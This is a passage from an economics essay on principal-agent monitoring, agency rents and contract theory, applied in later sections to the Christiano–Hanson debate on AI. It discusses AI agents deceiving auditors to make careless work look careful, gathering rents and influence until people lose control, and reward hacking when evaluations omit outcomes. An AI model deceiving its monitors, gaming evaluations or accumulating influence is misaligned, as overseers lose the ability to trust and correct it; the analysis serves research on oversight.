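Someone who is indifferent to risk and has no better use for the time need only compare the gain *Y* with the expected penalty *pF*. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of punishment deters more than a change in its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. In his own formula, equal percentage changes give this result only if offenders like risk; if they dislike it, severity has the larger effect.

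Applying the comparison to the buyer requires an adjustment for false alarms. An honest buyer also faces some chance of punishment, so only the added chance deters. If the buyer gains *g* from each unit diverted, the total gain is *gnδ*, while the added expected penalty is at most *Fδ*√*n*/(2*σ*). The amount *δ* cancels, leaving a threshold:

*F* = 2*gσ*√*n*.

Below this penalty, a risk-neutral buyer does better by diverting a little on every order than by being honest, whichever alarm rule the hospital uses. The following table assumes *σ* = 10 and a buyer who keeps everything diverted, so *g* = 1.

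| Orders per review | Diverted per order at 10 points of added risk | Total diverted | Penalty below which deterrence is impossible | That penalty per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

As a review covers more records, the penalty needed to deter theft thus shrinks relative to the volume of business but grows in absolute terms. This is a problem when limited liability caps the penalty. Suppose the hospital's harshest penalty is dismissal, which costs the buyer $30,000, or 300 units. Dismissal can't deter small, steady theft once a review covers more than 225 orders. The hospital could raise the cap by paying more than other employers, so that the buyer has more to lose.

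A weaker motive is easier to deter. The buyer in the earlier example valued dealing with an old colleague at $2,000 but cost the hospital $30,000, which makes *g* about 0.07. The threshold over 10,000 orders is then about 133 units, so the bound no longer rules out deterring the buyer with the threat of dismissal.

A penalty above the threshold may still fail to deter, because real alarm rules perform worse than the bound. With false alarms in 5 per cent of reviews, small diversions raise the chance of an alarm so slowly that the penalty has to be almost five times the threshold. For a thief facing a review of 100 orders, the penalty would be about 970 units. An honest buyer would face an expected penalty of nearly 50 units at every review and would want compensation for it.

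Reviewing more often lowers the threshold for each review but produces more false alarms. If the hospital split the 10,000 orders into 100 reviews, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and dismissed the buyer after any alarm, an honest buyer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping the job.

### Long relationships and periodic review

In a long relationship, the principal can wait for reliable evidence and still have something to withdraw. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed a case where the agent privately chooses the probability of success in each period and the principal sees only whether the period ends in success or failure. Neither party can make a binding long-term commitment.

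Radner's solution is a "review strategy". The principal pays a constant wage for *R* periods and then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count reaches the number expected from proper effort, minus a margin of error. A new review begins straight after a pass, but after a failure the two first spend a while behaving as they would in a one-off deal, which is less cooperative and worse for both. If the principal ever withholds the agreed wage during a review, the agent retaliates in the same way, so the arrangement needs no outside enforcement.

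The margin has to grow faster than the square root of *R*, so that an honest agent almost never fails through bad luck, but more slowly than *R*, so that the permitted slack becomes a negligible share of the work. Suppose proper effort makes 80 per cent of deliveries punctual, and the margin is *R* to the power of three quarters. A review of 100 deliveries then requires 49 to be punctual, and a review of 10,000 requires 7,000. An honest buyer's chance of failing is at most 1.6 per cent in the first review and 0.16 per cent in the second. The slack falls from about 32 per cent of deliveries to 10 per cent, but the number of extra late deliveries it allows rises from about 32 to 1,000. Any margin that reliably protects an honest agent has to allow more late deliveries in longer reviews, because chance variation in the number of punctual deliveries grows with the square root of *R*.

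Radner proved that such arrangements can come arbitrarily close to efficient behaviour if both parties care enough about the future. He had already shown in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981) that long but finite relationships can also support nearly efficient cooperation, provided that the parties don't deviate for very small gains.

Review strategies leave some waste. An agent who meets the quota early can coast until the review ends, and one who falls hopelessly behind has no reason to keep trying. Radner suggested sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and lengthening the punishment after a larger shortfall, but did not know whether these changes would produce the best attainable arrangement. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) examined a related refinement, in which the principal or a mediator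 keeps the performance signals private. They found that, under a condition on how well the signals distinguish different behaviour, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same order as it does when everyone sees the signals, as the parties become more patient.

Radner's proof also assumes that luck is independent from one period to the next. He noted that the proof would not hold in general if the agent observed a random event at the start that affected payoffs throughout the relationship. An example is a buyer who knows from the first day that gloves will be cheap for years.

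### Rich data and lenient standards

*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies a principal who receives many signals about a single choice by the agent, such as repeated scans of a finished product or course reviews from many students. The principal wants to induce a particular action from a risk-averse agent at the lowest cost. With perfect monitoring, the principal would only have to compensate the agent for effort. With imperfect monitoring, the principal must also compensate the agent for bearing risk, as in the linear model.

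They found that the extra cost of imperfect monitoring to the principal shrinks exponentially as the number of signals grows. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of signals under the wanted action and under the hardest-to-detect action that would take the agent less effort. A contract with two wages, one for passing a test and one for failing, achieves the same rate as the most elaborate contract. Linear contracts do far worse. In their numerical example, the principal would pay about 16.1 under perfect monitoring. With 20 signals, the best linear contract costs about 0.65 more, while a pass–fail contract costs less than 0.004 more.

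The standard for passing has to be as lenient as possible without making shirking worthwhile. When data are plentiful, an agent who shirks will almost certainly fail even a lenient test. The remaining waste comes mainly from the small chance that a conscientious agent fails, because the principal has to compensate the agent for the risk of an undeserved low wage. Frick and colleagues cite a survey in which firms with bonus contracts most commonly reported paying the bonus to at least three quarters of their workers.

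By the same reasoning, a principal with enough signals should prefer a monitoring system that flags 80 per cent of shirkers and 1 per cent of conscientious workers to one that flags 99 per cent of shirkers and 20 per cent of conscientious workers. The first system misses more shirkers on each occasion, but it rarely flags good workers. Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2023) similarly finds, in a model of employment over time, that a principal who wants persistent effort should use rare but informative bad news that leads to immediate dismissal.

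The exponential improvement and the square-root result rest on different assumptions about what the agent can choose. Frick and colleagues assume a finite list of actions, so the smallest possible departure has a fixed size, and enough data will expose it. A buyer who must divert at least 1 unit per order, with *σ* = 10, stands out clearly after 10,000 orders. Under the square-root result, the buyer can choose any amount, so he takes less from each order as records accumulate but can still divert more in total. The exponential result also holds if the agent changes behaviour occasionally, though the rate falls in proportion to the number of changes. It doesn't cover an agent who can adjust as often as the signals arrive.

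Pass-fail tests also arise when each signal costs money. In *Optimal Monitoring Design* (2020), Georgiadis and Szentes let the principal buy independent signals at a constant price. The principal does best by buying signals until the evidence reaches an upper or lower threshold, then paying one of two wages.

Companies that train language models face this kind of problem with the people who label their data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats an annotator as an agent whose care the company can't observe directly. The company can compare the annotator's labels with an expert's, or check whether the annotator labels the same item consistently. Either method gives a noisy pass or fail, which the company must then use to set pay. An annotator who skims one item in fifty is like the buyer who takes $2 an order, because a small sample of labels will seldom distinguish carelessness from honest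 error.

### When the principal stops looking

These results all take the supply of signals as given, but a principal who finds monitoring expensive will direct it towards places that look risky. New York City inspectors looking for illegally subdivided apartments used to find conditions severe enough to order people out in 13 per cent of the complaints they followed up. After the city began to predict violations from combined municipal data, the figure rose above 70 per cent. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites this case as an example of the promise of such methods. However, the figure covers only the buildings that inspectors visited and does not measure conditions in those they skipped.

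Che and colleagues model a principal who oversees many agents, each of whom rarely has an opportunity to offend. The risk in the environment switches between high and low without the principal seeing it, and opportunities appear only when it is high. Catching an offence proves that the risk is high. Checking and finding none makes the principal more confident that the risk is low, and more so the more the principal checks. A principal who checks only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost stops once the risk seems low, and then doesn't notice when it rises again. In the long run, this principal does no better than one who ignores the data.

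Under the best policy, the principal keeps up some monitoring to gather information, even when the monitoring isn't immediately worthwhile. This also deters offences, because agents know the principal will keep checking to get data, even though it has made no binding promise to do so. The benefit disappears if agents see the same detection data as the principal, because they can then work out how closely the principal is watching at each moment.

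How far the agent can move undetected depends on how many orders the hospital checks in each area. With an added risk of 10 points and *σ* = 10, checking 100 orders in a ward allows a shift of 0.2 units per order, while checking four allows a shift of 1 unit. If the hospital checks none because the ward has always looked clean, its records impose no limit.

### The single irreversible act

Review lets a principal accumulate evidence over time, stop the misconduct and withdraw something the agent values. If the agent does the damage in one irreversible act, the principal can only withdraw something the agent values.

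If a buyer diverts 1 unit from every order and the hospital accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it needs about 1,080 orders to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the buyer. By then it has lost about 1,080 units, but it keeps the other 8,920 that the buyer would have taken by the ten-thousandth order. If the buyer instead transfers $500,000 to a private account and leaves the country, the hospital saves nothing by discovering the theft the next morning.

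Later detection can then deter only through the penalty, which has to outweigh the whole gain after allowing for delay and the chance of escaping discovery. Suppose the buyer expects a 90 per cent chance of discovery after a year, and values a dollar lost in a year's time at 80 cents today. The penalty would have to be at least $500,000/(0.9 × 0.8), or about $694,000. Even if discovery were certain and immediate, it would have to be $500,000, and dismissal costs the buyer only $30,000. As Radner observed of repeated relationships, the threat of future punishment deters less the more heavily the agent discounts the future. An agent who plans to leave gives no weight to future dealings with the principal, and a program that carries nothing from one run to the next has no future income to forfeit.

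In the model that opened this section, the agent stays within *ρ* only if the penalty for crossing it is large enough. With |*β*| = 5 and *ρ* = 1, moving from the edge of the range to its ideal action gains the agent (5 − 1)²/2 = 8. If detection is certain but the penalty is less than 8, the agent takes its ideal action, and the principal's loss rises from 0.5 to 12.5. Such an act may also be so rare that it barely affects the correlation between what the two parties value.

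A check before the act removes the opportunity to divert money. If the bank won't release a large transfer without a second signature, the hospital doesn't need to deter the buyer with the threat of punishment. The hospital could require that signature only for payments above $10,000, which would cost far less than countersigning every order, and leave smaller diversions to the statistical review.

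## When imperfect monitoring costs the principal and when it pays the agent

Dismissal deters an agent only if the job is worth more to the agent than the alternatives, so a principal who relies on it may have to pay more than it otherwise would. That extra pay is an agency rent. Wei Dai asked for a model in which imperfect monitoring produces such a rent. A reply under Carlier and Davidson's post said that with perfect monitoring, a contract could punish shirking. That explains why perfect monitoring removes the rent, but not why imperfect monitoring should create one.

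Imperfect monitoring often doesn't earn the agent anything extra. Suppose the hospital wants its buyer to search carefully before placing a large order. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and pay means pay on top of the salary the buyer could earn elsewhere. Careful search takes effort that the buyer values at *c* = 10. The hospital can't see the search, but an auditor later passes or fails the file. The auditor passes careful work with probability *p₁* = 0.8 and careless work with probability *p₀* = 0.4. The hospital makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the principal does in the lecture model that Wei Dai cited. If the hospital could watch the search, it would pay 10 for care and nothing for carelessness, and the buyer would earn no rent.

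### An agent who can bear any loss

Suppose the buyer is indifferent to risk and can pay the hospital after a fail. The hospital pays the buyer 15 after a pass and charges 10 after a fail. A careful buyer then receives 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 on average, which exactly covers the effort. A careless buyer receives 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0 on average and is no better off than a careful one. A slightly larger gap between the two payments would make care strictly better for the buyer. The hospital pays 10 on average, the same as if it could watch the buyer, and the buyer gains nothing from being unobserved.

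Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved a general version of this result. Under any contract with a risk-neutral agent, even one that depends on the agent's actions, the principal receives some amount on average. The principal can instead demand that amount as a fixed sum and let the agent keep the rest. The principal is no worse off, because a certain sum is at least as good as an uncertain one with the same average. The agent is no worse off either, since it could behave as before and receive the same on average. In effect the agent buys the business and works for itself, so its objective becomes the principal's and the principal gains nothing by monitoring its actions.

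The argument holds only if both parties observe the payoff, and a hospital that cannot put a figure on its own interest does not observe it. The argument also sets no limit on the agent's losses. If the order goes wrong and costs $500,000, the buyer has to cover it.

### An agent who dislikes risk

Most people would refuse such a contract or demand compensation for the risk. Suppose the buyer has the utility function from the linear model with *k* = 0.05, and so would pay about 2.4 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 10. The cheapest contract that induces care then pays the buyer about 17.84 after a pass and charges 6.64 after a fail. The payment averages 12.95, or 2.95 more than the effort costs.

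As in the linear model, the extra 2.95 only compensates the buyer for the risk, so it is a cost to the hospital but not a rent for the buyer. Imperfect monitoring can therefore cost the principal money even in Wei Dai's lecture model, where the agent earns no rent.

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Holmström showed that under fairly general conditions, hidden effort makes the best available contract strictly worse than the ideal one when the agent is risk-averse. In his example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's average running time before it breaks down. The owner sees only how long the machine actually ran, which depends partly on luck. Holmström gives the two parties' welfare fixed weights and finds that the weighted total falls from 3/4 to 9/16 when the owner can't see the effort. With those weights, the repairman gains and the owner loses. If we instead hold the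 repairman's utility constant to isolate the loss from hidden effort, the owner nets about 0.19 when effort is hidden and 0.32 when it is visible.

### An agent with little to lose

Suppose the buyer is again indifferent to risk, but an employment contract guarantees the ordinary salary. The buyer then has limited liability, which means the hospital can add to the buyer's pay after a pass but can't reduce it after a fail.

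Let the bonus for a pass be *B*. A careful buyer expects *p₁B* − *c*, and a careless buyer expects *p₀B*. Care is worthwhile only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires

*B* ≥ *c*/(*p₁* − *p₀*).

The smallest sufficient bonus is 10/0.4 = 25. A careful buyer receives it 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 20, and spends 10 on effort. The buyer keeps

rent = *p₀c*/(*p₁* − *p₀*) = 10.

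This rent of 10 equals what a careless buyer would expect to earn from a 40 per cent chance of a bonus of 25. The hospital can't reduce that amount without making the bonus too small to motivate care, so it has to leave a careful buyer at least as much. If the auditor passed careless work only 20 per cent of the time, the bonus would fall to 16.67 and the rent to 3.33.

| Buyer | *p₀* | Pay after a pass | Pay after a fail | Average pay | Rent |
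|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk, can bear losses | 0.4 | 15.00 | −10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Dislikes risk, can bear losses | 0.4 | 17.84 | −6.64 | 12.95 | 0 |
| Indifferent to risk, limited liability | 0.4 | 25.00 | 0 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| Indifferent to risk, can bear losses | 0.2 | 13.33 | −3.33 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Dislikes risk, can bear losses | 0.2 | 14.87 | −2.46 | 11.41 | 0 |
| Indifferent to risk, limited liability | 0.2 | 16.67 | 0 | 13.33 | 3.33 |

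In this model, which is the one Wei Dai asked for, the hospital has all the bargaining power and the buyer still earns a rent. The size of the rent depends on both the auditor's errors and the minimum the buyer must be paid. If the hospital could withhold 4 of the salary after a fail, the rent at *p₀* = 0.4 would drop from 10 to 6. If it could withhold 10, there would be no rent.

Which kind of monitoring error matters more depends on the buyer's attitude to risk and ability to bear losses. The previous section compared a lenient system, which flags 80 per cent of shirkers and 1 per cent of conscientious workers, with a strict one, which flags 99 per cent and 20 per cent. If the buyer is risk-averse and can bear losses, the lenient system is better, because the risk premium is about 0.04 rather than 0.85. If the buyer is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the strict system is better,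 because it leaves a rent of 0.13 rather than 2.53. Wrongly failing careful work means a larger bonus paid less often, which a risk-neutral buyer doesn't mind, but wrongly passing careless work lets the buyer collect the bonus without taking care.

A rent can also lead to a residual loss, because the principal may give up on careful work rather than pay the rent. Suppose careful search is worth 15 to the hospital. The hospital would pay 10 for care if it could watch the buyer, but at *p₀* = 0.4 it would have to pay 20, so it accepts careless work. The buyer then earns no rent, and the two parties together lose 5, the value of care (15) minus the buyer's effort (10). As *p₀* rises from zero, the rent grows until it reaches 5 at a *p₀* of about 0.27, then falls to zero because the hospital stops paying for care. The forum reader's suggestion that worse monitoring always lets the agent get away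 with more is therefore wrong if "more" means a larger rent.

### Why rivals do not bid the rent away

Competition need not remove such rents, although Wei Dai expected it to. Suppose another buyer offers to do the search for a bonus of 22. This buyer would net 0.8 × 22 − 10 = 7.6 with care and 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 without it, so the hospital expects a careless search and turns the offer down. A rival could instead offer to pay 10 up front for the job, but a buyer who could do that could also bear a loss, so the hospital wouldn't have had to pay a rent to begin with.

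Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, analyzed the same problem for a lasting job in which the only punishment is dismissal. A worker either works, which takes effort *e* a year, or shirks. The employer catches shirkers at rate *q*, so catching one takes 1/*q* years on average. Jobs also end for unrelated reasons at rate *b*, and workers discount the future at rate *r* (here an interest rate, not a correlation). Let *V* be the lifetime value of being unemployed, so *rV* is its annual equivalent.

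Shirking saves *e* a year but brings a yearly risk *q* of losing the job. Working is therefore worthwhile only if the job is worth at least *e*/*q* more than unemployment. Because the job may end anyway and the future counts for less, providing that advantage takes (*r* + *b*)*e*/*q* a year. The wage *w* must satisfy

*w* ≥ *rV* + *e* + (*r* + *b*)*e*/*q*.

The first two terms compensate the worker for giving up unemployment and for the effort, and the last is the rent. Suppose effort costs $10,000 a year, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and 15 per cent of jobs end each year for unrelated reasons. If the employer takes two years on average to catch a shirker (*q* = 0.5), the rent is $4,000 a year. If it takes six months on average (*q* = 2), the rent falls to $1,000, and it approaches zero as detection becomes immediate. An employer can choose between monitoring more closely and paying more,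 and in this example the closer monitoring is worth up to $3,000 a year for each worker.

If workers could immediately get another job at the same wage, they would all shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that unemployment must therefore be high enough to make dismissal costly. With the numbers above, *q* = 0.5 and no unemployment benefits, employers would have to pay $41,000 a year to prevent shirking when 10 per cent of workers are unemployed, and $71,000 when 5 per cent are. Unemployed workers would accept less, but they can't credibly promise not to shirk at a lower wage.

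Workers could make the promise credible by posting a bond, here $20,000, that they would lose if caught shirking. Competition for jobs could then remove the rent. Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why this may not happen. Workers may not have the money, particularly when poor detection requires a large bond, and borrowing doesn't help much if they can escape the debt through bankruptcy. An employer could also falsely accuse a worker to keep the bond, and a court would find it hard to determine who was telling the truth.

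Paying workers less at first and more later works like a bond, and it also tempts the employer to fire them before the higher pay begins. A reputation for honesty only partly restrains employers, because applicants may not know why earlier workers lost their jobs. Akerlof and Katz studied pay over a worker's career without explicit bonds and found that, in a variety of simplified cases, a firm does better to pay a wage premium than to accept shirking early in the contract.

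### What better information is worth

Holmström's 1979 paper also established the informativeness principle, that a signal improves the contract with a risk-averse agent if it adds anything to what the principal can already infer about the agent's effort. The signal may be very noisy, and the agent need not affect it. An index of world glove prices, for example, helps the hospital tell whether a low invoice reflects good buying or low market prices. A coin toss does not help, because it is unrelated to both the agent's work and glove prices.

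A signal about effort also has value under limited liability. In the buyer's example, suppose the hospital hires a second auditor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and pays the bonus only if both pass the file. Careful work then earns the bonus with probability 0.64 and careless work with probability 0.16. The rent falls from 10 to 3.33, so the second auditor is worth up to 6.67 to the hospital. A third would reduce the rent to 1.43, and so would be worth at most 1.90.

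The principle has limits because Holmström's original result assumes that the agent is most tempted to put in slightly less effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point out that the agent may be most tempted to do something quite different. In one of their examples, an agent may shirk or may invest in a hopeless project that suits his research interests. If the project is the greater temptation, a record of office hours doesn't help, because he can come to work every day and still fund the project. Likewise, a log of the buyer's hours doesn't help if the buyer spends those hours steering orders to an old colleague.

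Chaigneau and colleagues therefore consider signals that help distinguish the wanted action from every alternative. Such a signal can still be worthless when several alternatives tempt the agent equally, because adjusting pay to discourage one may encourage another by the same amount. They prove that, except in exact coincidences of this kind, the signal always has value if the principal loses anything because the action is hidden.

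The value to the principal of a less noisy performance measure may still be tiny. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) studied a risk-neutral agent with limited liability whose pay cannot fall as measured performance rises and cannot rise faster than performance does. The best contract pays the agent nothing up to a performance threshold and every dollar above it. Reducing the noise saves the principal money by making large payments due to luck less likely, but it can also strengthen or weaken the agent's incentives.

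Suppose careful search raises measured savings by $100,000 on average, and chance adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $100,000. If care costs the buyer $50,000, the best threshold is $50,000 above the average for careless search, and the rent is about $19,800. Halving the noise reduces the rent to about $4,200.

If care costs only $1,000, the threshold is about $292,000 above the careless average, and the buyer needs both care and a good deal of luck to reach it. If the noise were halved under the same contract, the buyer would almost never be that lucky, and the average reward for care would fall from $1,000 to less than $1. The hospital would have to lower the threshold to restore the incentive. Because the rent was only about $50, a better measure could save the hospital no more than that, so it might reasonably accept some noise.

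### Rents from scarcity and rents from hidden knowledge

An agent without rivals can earn a rent even under perfect monitoring, but only if it can bargain. Suppose an order is worth 30 to the hospital if the buyer searches carefully and nothing otherwise, and the search still costs the buyer 10. An irreplaceable buyer who can name the price will ask for 30 and keep 20 after the cost of the search, even if the hospital watches every step. If the hospital can instead make a final offer and stick to it, the same buyer gets 10, which only covers the search.

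This rent comes from scarcity, and competition removes it. The table below compares the buyer's rent when the hospital makes the offer to one of many rival buyers with the rent when a sole buyer sets the price. Both cases assume the limited-liability floor and *p₀* = 0.4.

| | Hospital sees the search | Hospital sees only the auditor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many equally good buyers | 0 | 10 |
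| One buyer who names the price | 20 | 20 |

The rents in the bottom right-hand corner don't add up to 30, because pay high enough to exploit scarcity already leaves room for the bonus that induces care. Imperfect monitoring sets a minimum below which competition can't push the rent. Davidson's claim in the forum discussion that competition between workers would eliminate agency rents is therefore too strong when liability is limited. The post quotes a more careful claim from *The (Ir)resistible Rise of Agency Rents*, that an auction would let a principal choose the agent with the smallest incentive problem. If one buyer finds careful search easier, at a cost of 6 instead of 10, hiring that buyer reduces the rent from 10 to 6, but further bidding doesn't remove the remaining 6.

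The correlation between the agent's proxy and the principal's interests has a limited role here. If the agent's work doesn't benefit the principal, there is no surplus to bargain over. If it does, closer alignment may increase the agent's rent, because a scarce agent who pursues exactly what the principal wants can charge more than one whose work is only partly useful.

Agents can also earn rents from private information. Suppose half the available buyers can search at a cost of 6 and half at a cost of 10, and the hospital can't tell them apart. If it offers 10 so that either kind will accept, the more efficient buyer keeps 4, however closely the hospital watches the search. Competition among efficient buyers would reduce this rent. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) finds that when an agent has both hidden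 costs and hidden effort, the best contract always mixes features of the solutions to each problem, even when effort and production are technically separate.

So perfect monitoring of the agent's actions removes the rent from hidden action, while rents from scarcity and private knowledge can survive it.

### The dispute over AI

In the first part of Christiano's scenario, which Hanson was responding to, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profit or less reported crime, and these goals gradually diverge from what people want. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence, and humans eventually lose control in a sudden breakdown.

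Hanson read this as a prediction that agency problems will grow until people are worse off than without AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he argued that rents and agency failures probably grow in proportion to the activity. If AI systems double the value of what people do, the losses should roughly double too, leaving people better off overall. He listed many factors that the literature has found to make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, impatience, risk aversion, unusual agents and agents who can coordinate, but greater intelligence was not among them. He noted that most models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically produce modest rents. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers.

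Whether the limited-liability model supports Hanson depends on which parameters intelligence changes. A more capable buyer may find careful search easier, which lowers *c*. If *c* falls from 10 to 5, the rent at *p₀* = 0.4 falls from 10 to 5. But such a buyer may also be better at making careless work look careful, which raises *p₀*. If *p₀* rises to 0.6 as *c* falls to 5, the rent is 0.6 × 5/0.2 = 15. A model with a perfectly rational agent and a fixed *p₀* can't show this second effect, because fixing *p₀* fixes how well the agent can deceive the auditor.

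Christiano also replied to Hanson that economists usually assume the principal, like the agent, is perfectly rational. He thought most economists would treat an agent's greater intelligence much like better information, which does make agency problems worse. Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause trouble, such as knowledge of the agent's own effort and ability, and that smarter agents don't necessarily have much more of it. In the case of the young monarch, Christiano argued that the child suffers when a neighbouring king gets smarter advisers, because competing with that king means ceding more and more influence to advisers whose work the child can't follow.

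Carlier and Davidson report that Christiano also thinks ordinary rents, not just unusually large ones, are enough for his scenario. These rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people, who had been the only power in the world, would have to compete with them. People might be wealthier than before and still lose much of their share of influence over the future, and a later conflict could leave them worse off in absolute terms. The large loss would come from what the systems later did with their gains, which agency models don't address.

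This reply makes the existence of rents more important than their size, at least at first. Christiano and Hanson agree that rents would be what enriches AI systems rather than their owners. The systems could gain influence this way if they earn even small rents and can save them, but not if owners can keep them at the minimum they need to operate, as the hospital does with a risk-neutral buyer who can bear losses.

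Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against either part of the scenario. They call the models brittle because the results depend heavily on detailed assumptions, and they don't expect a general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be. The buyer's example supports this, since changing the minimum pay by $10,000 was enough to create or remove the whole rent.

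They also found very few models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. A long search and conversations with several contract theorists turned up two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that nothing prevents economists from building such models, but that the questions economists usually ask don't require them. One forum reader praised the research but noted that they hadn't explained in the post how they searched, which matters because their conclusion rests on not finding something. Hanson said that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge additional rents.

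Economists have also done little work on actions the principal has never thought of. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, said that such a model is easy to write down. For example, a principal might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do so would kill everyone. The harmful result follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it, and Garrett warned against treating the lack of research as evidence that it can't happen. A commenter objected that principals in real agency relationships fail to foresee many things, so economists would have had every reason to model this if ignoring it left much unexplained.

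The models also usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. The hospital's bonus works only if the hospital can withhold it. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that institutions might be too weak to hold advanced AI systems to their contracts. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon notice and stop using such systems. A reader doubted this, because people might tolerate small losses from unenforceable contracts with otherwise profitable systems, and so remain exposed to a rare but very large loss.

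The post attributes to Hanson the belief that the literature provides strong evidence against rents as high as Christiano's scenario seemed to require. Hanson objected that he had said only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, and his original post does put it that way. The difference matters because the literature has hardly examined agents more capable than their principals. It therefore can't show that such agents earn modest rents, but it can still be reasonable to ask anyone who predicts enormous rents for a model that produces them. Hanson also dismissed the complaint about brittle assumptions as one that critics could make against any theory. The complaint is stronger here than he allows, because the disputed assumptions include how well the agent can deceive its monitor, which largely determines the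 rent in the limited-liability model.

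## Outcomes that nobody measures

An agent can neglect an outcome that its monitor never examines without being skilled at deception. When the hospital tracked only one of the buyer's two departures from the hospital's interests, the other stayed where the buyer wanted it, and the tracking did not make it worse. But if the hospital pays the buyer based on what it tracks and the buyer's time is limited, tracking one outcome more closely can make another worse.

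### Attention follows pay

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

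The model assumes that the agent doesn't mind how its attention is divided among tasks, and that it enjoys work enough to do some for a flat wage. Suppose the hospital's buyer will happily work 40 hours a week for a salary, however the hours are divided. If *x* hours of negotiating prices and *y* hours of checking quality are worth 10*xy* dollars to the hospital, the hospital will ask for 20 hours of each, worth $4,000 a week.

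The hospital then buys software that measures the results of negotiation exactly and offers a small bonus based on them. An hour of negotiation now earns the buyer slightly more than an hour of checking and takes no more effort, so the buyer stops checking. The value falls to zero, even if the bonus also makes the buyer work longer hours. Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this result for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best linear contract contains no bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

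The software did no harm until the hospital based pay on it. In this model a principal can always ignore a measure, so sharper measurement never lowers the best value the principal could achieve. It lowers the actual value if the principal responds by offering a stronger bonus, as single-task models recommend. The linear model behind the cos²*θ* formula doesn't show this danger because an agent on a flat salary makes no effort, so a bonus has none to divert.

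In less extreme cases, a weak bonus is best. Let *s* be the amount by which unmeasured effort falls when measured effort rises by one unit. If noise imposes no cost, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

best bonus = value of a measured unit − *s* × value of an unmeasured unit.

If both kinds of work are worth $100 per unit and *s* is 0.8, the best bonus is $20. If measured work makes unmeasured work easier, so that *s* is −0.5, the best bonus is $150. If *s* is 0.8 and unmeasured work is worth $150, the formula gives −$20, a penalty for measured success. An agent who can freely lower the measure would do so to escape the penalty, and the best bonus is then zero.

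Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain pay in fast-food chains. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure, so they have a reason to protect it that a manager with a strong bonus on sales would lack. This fits the theory, but Holmström and Milgrom were explaining findings that already existed. They also use the theory to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely penalise late completion, but acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that clients often change the design during the work and this would nullify such a clause.

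One remedy is to divide the work between two people. Holmström and Milgrom find that the principal should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, and give the first job stronger incentives. The hospital could pay a negotiator by commission and a quality inspector by salary. This protects the inspector's time, but it doesn't stop the negotiator from winning discounts by accepting worse gloves.

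### Scoring some outcomes out of many

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask result to AI, warning that focusing only on a measurable task may worsen performance on an unmeasurable one. They also compare why people omit things from contracts with why they omit them from reward functions. Designers may not think of a circumstance, may find it too costly to specify, or may not know how to make a system learn it. Sometimes they omit an outcome deliberately, expecting to revise the reward once they know more.

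*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns the multitask argument into a model of AI training. A fraction *λ* of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest from the principal's interest. If an outcome is worth *w* to the principal and the evaluation gives it a weight of *r*, the agent gives it a weight of *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. An outcome that the evaluation omits gets only (1 − *λ*)*w*. The agent then divides a fixed budget of effort among the outcomes.

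Suppose a hospital's purchasing program has 10 units of effort to divide between price and reliability. The hospital values the two outcomes equally, and *e* units of effort on either one produce 2√*e* units of output. The ideal split is 5 units of effort on each, for a total value of about 8.94. The evaluation scores only price, with a weight of 1. Because of diminishing returns, the program divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights it places on the two outcomes.

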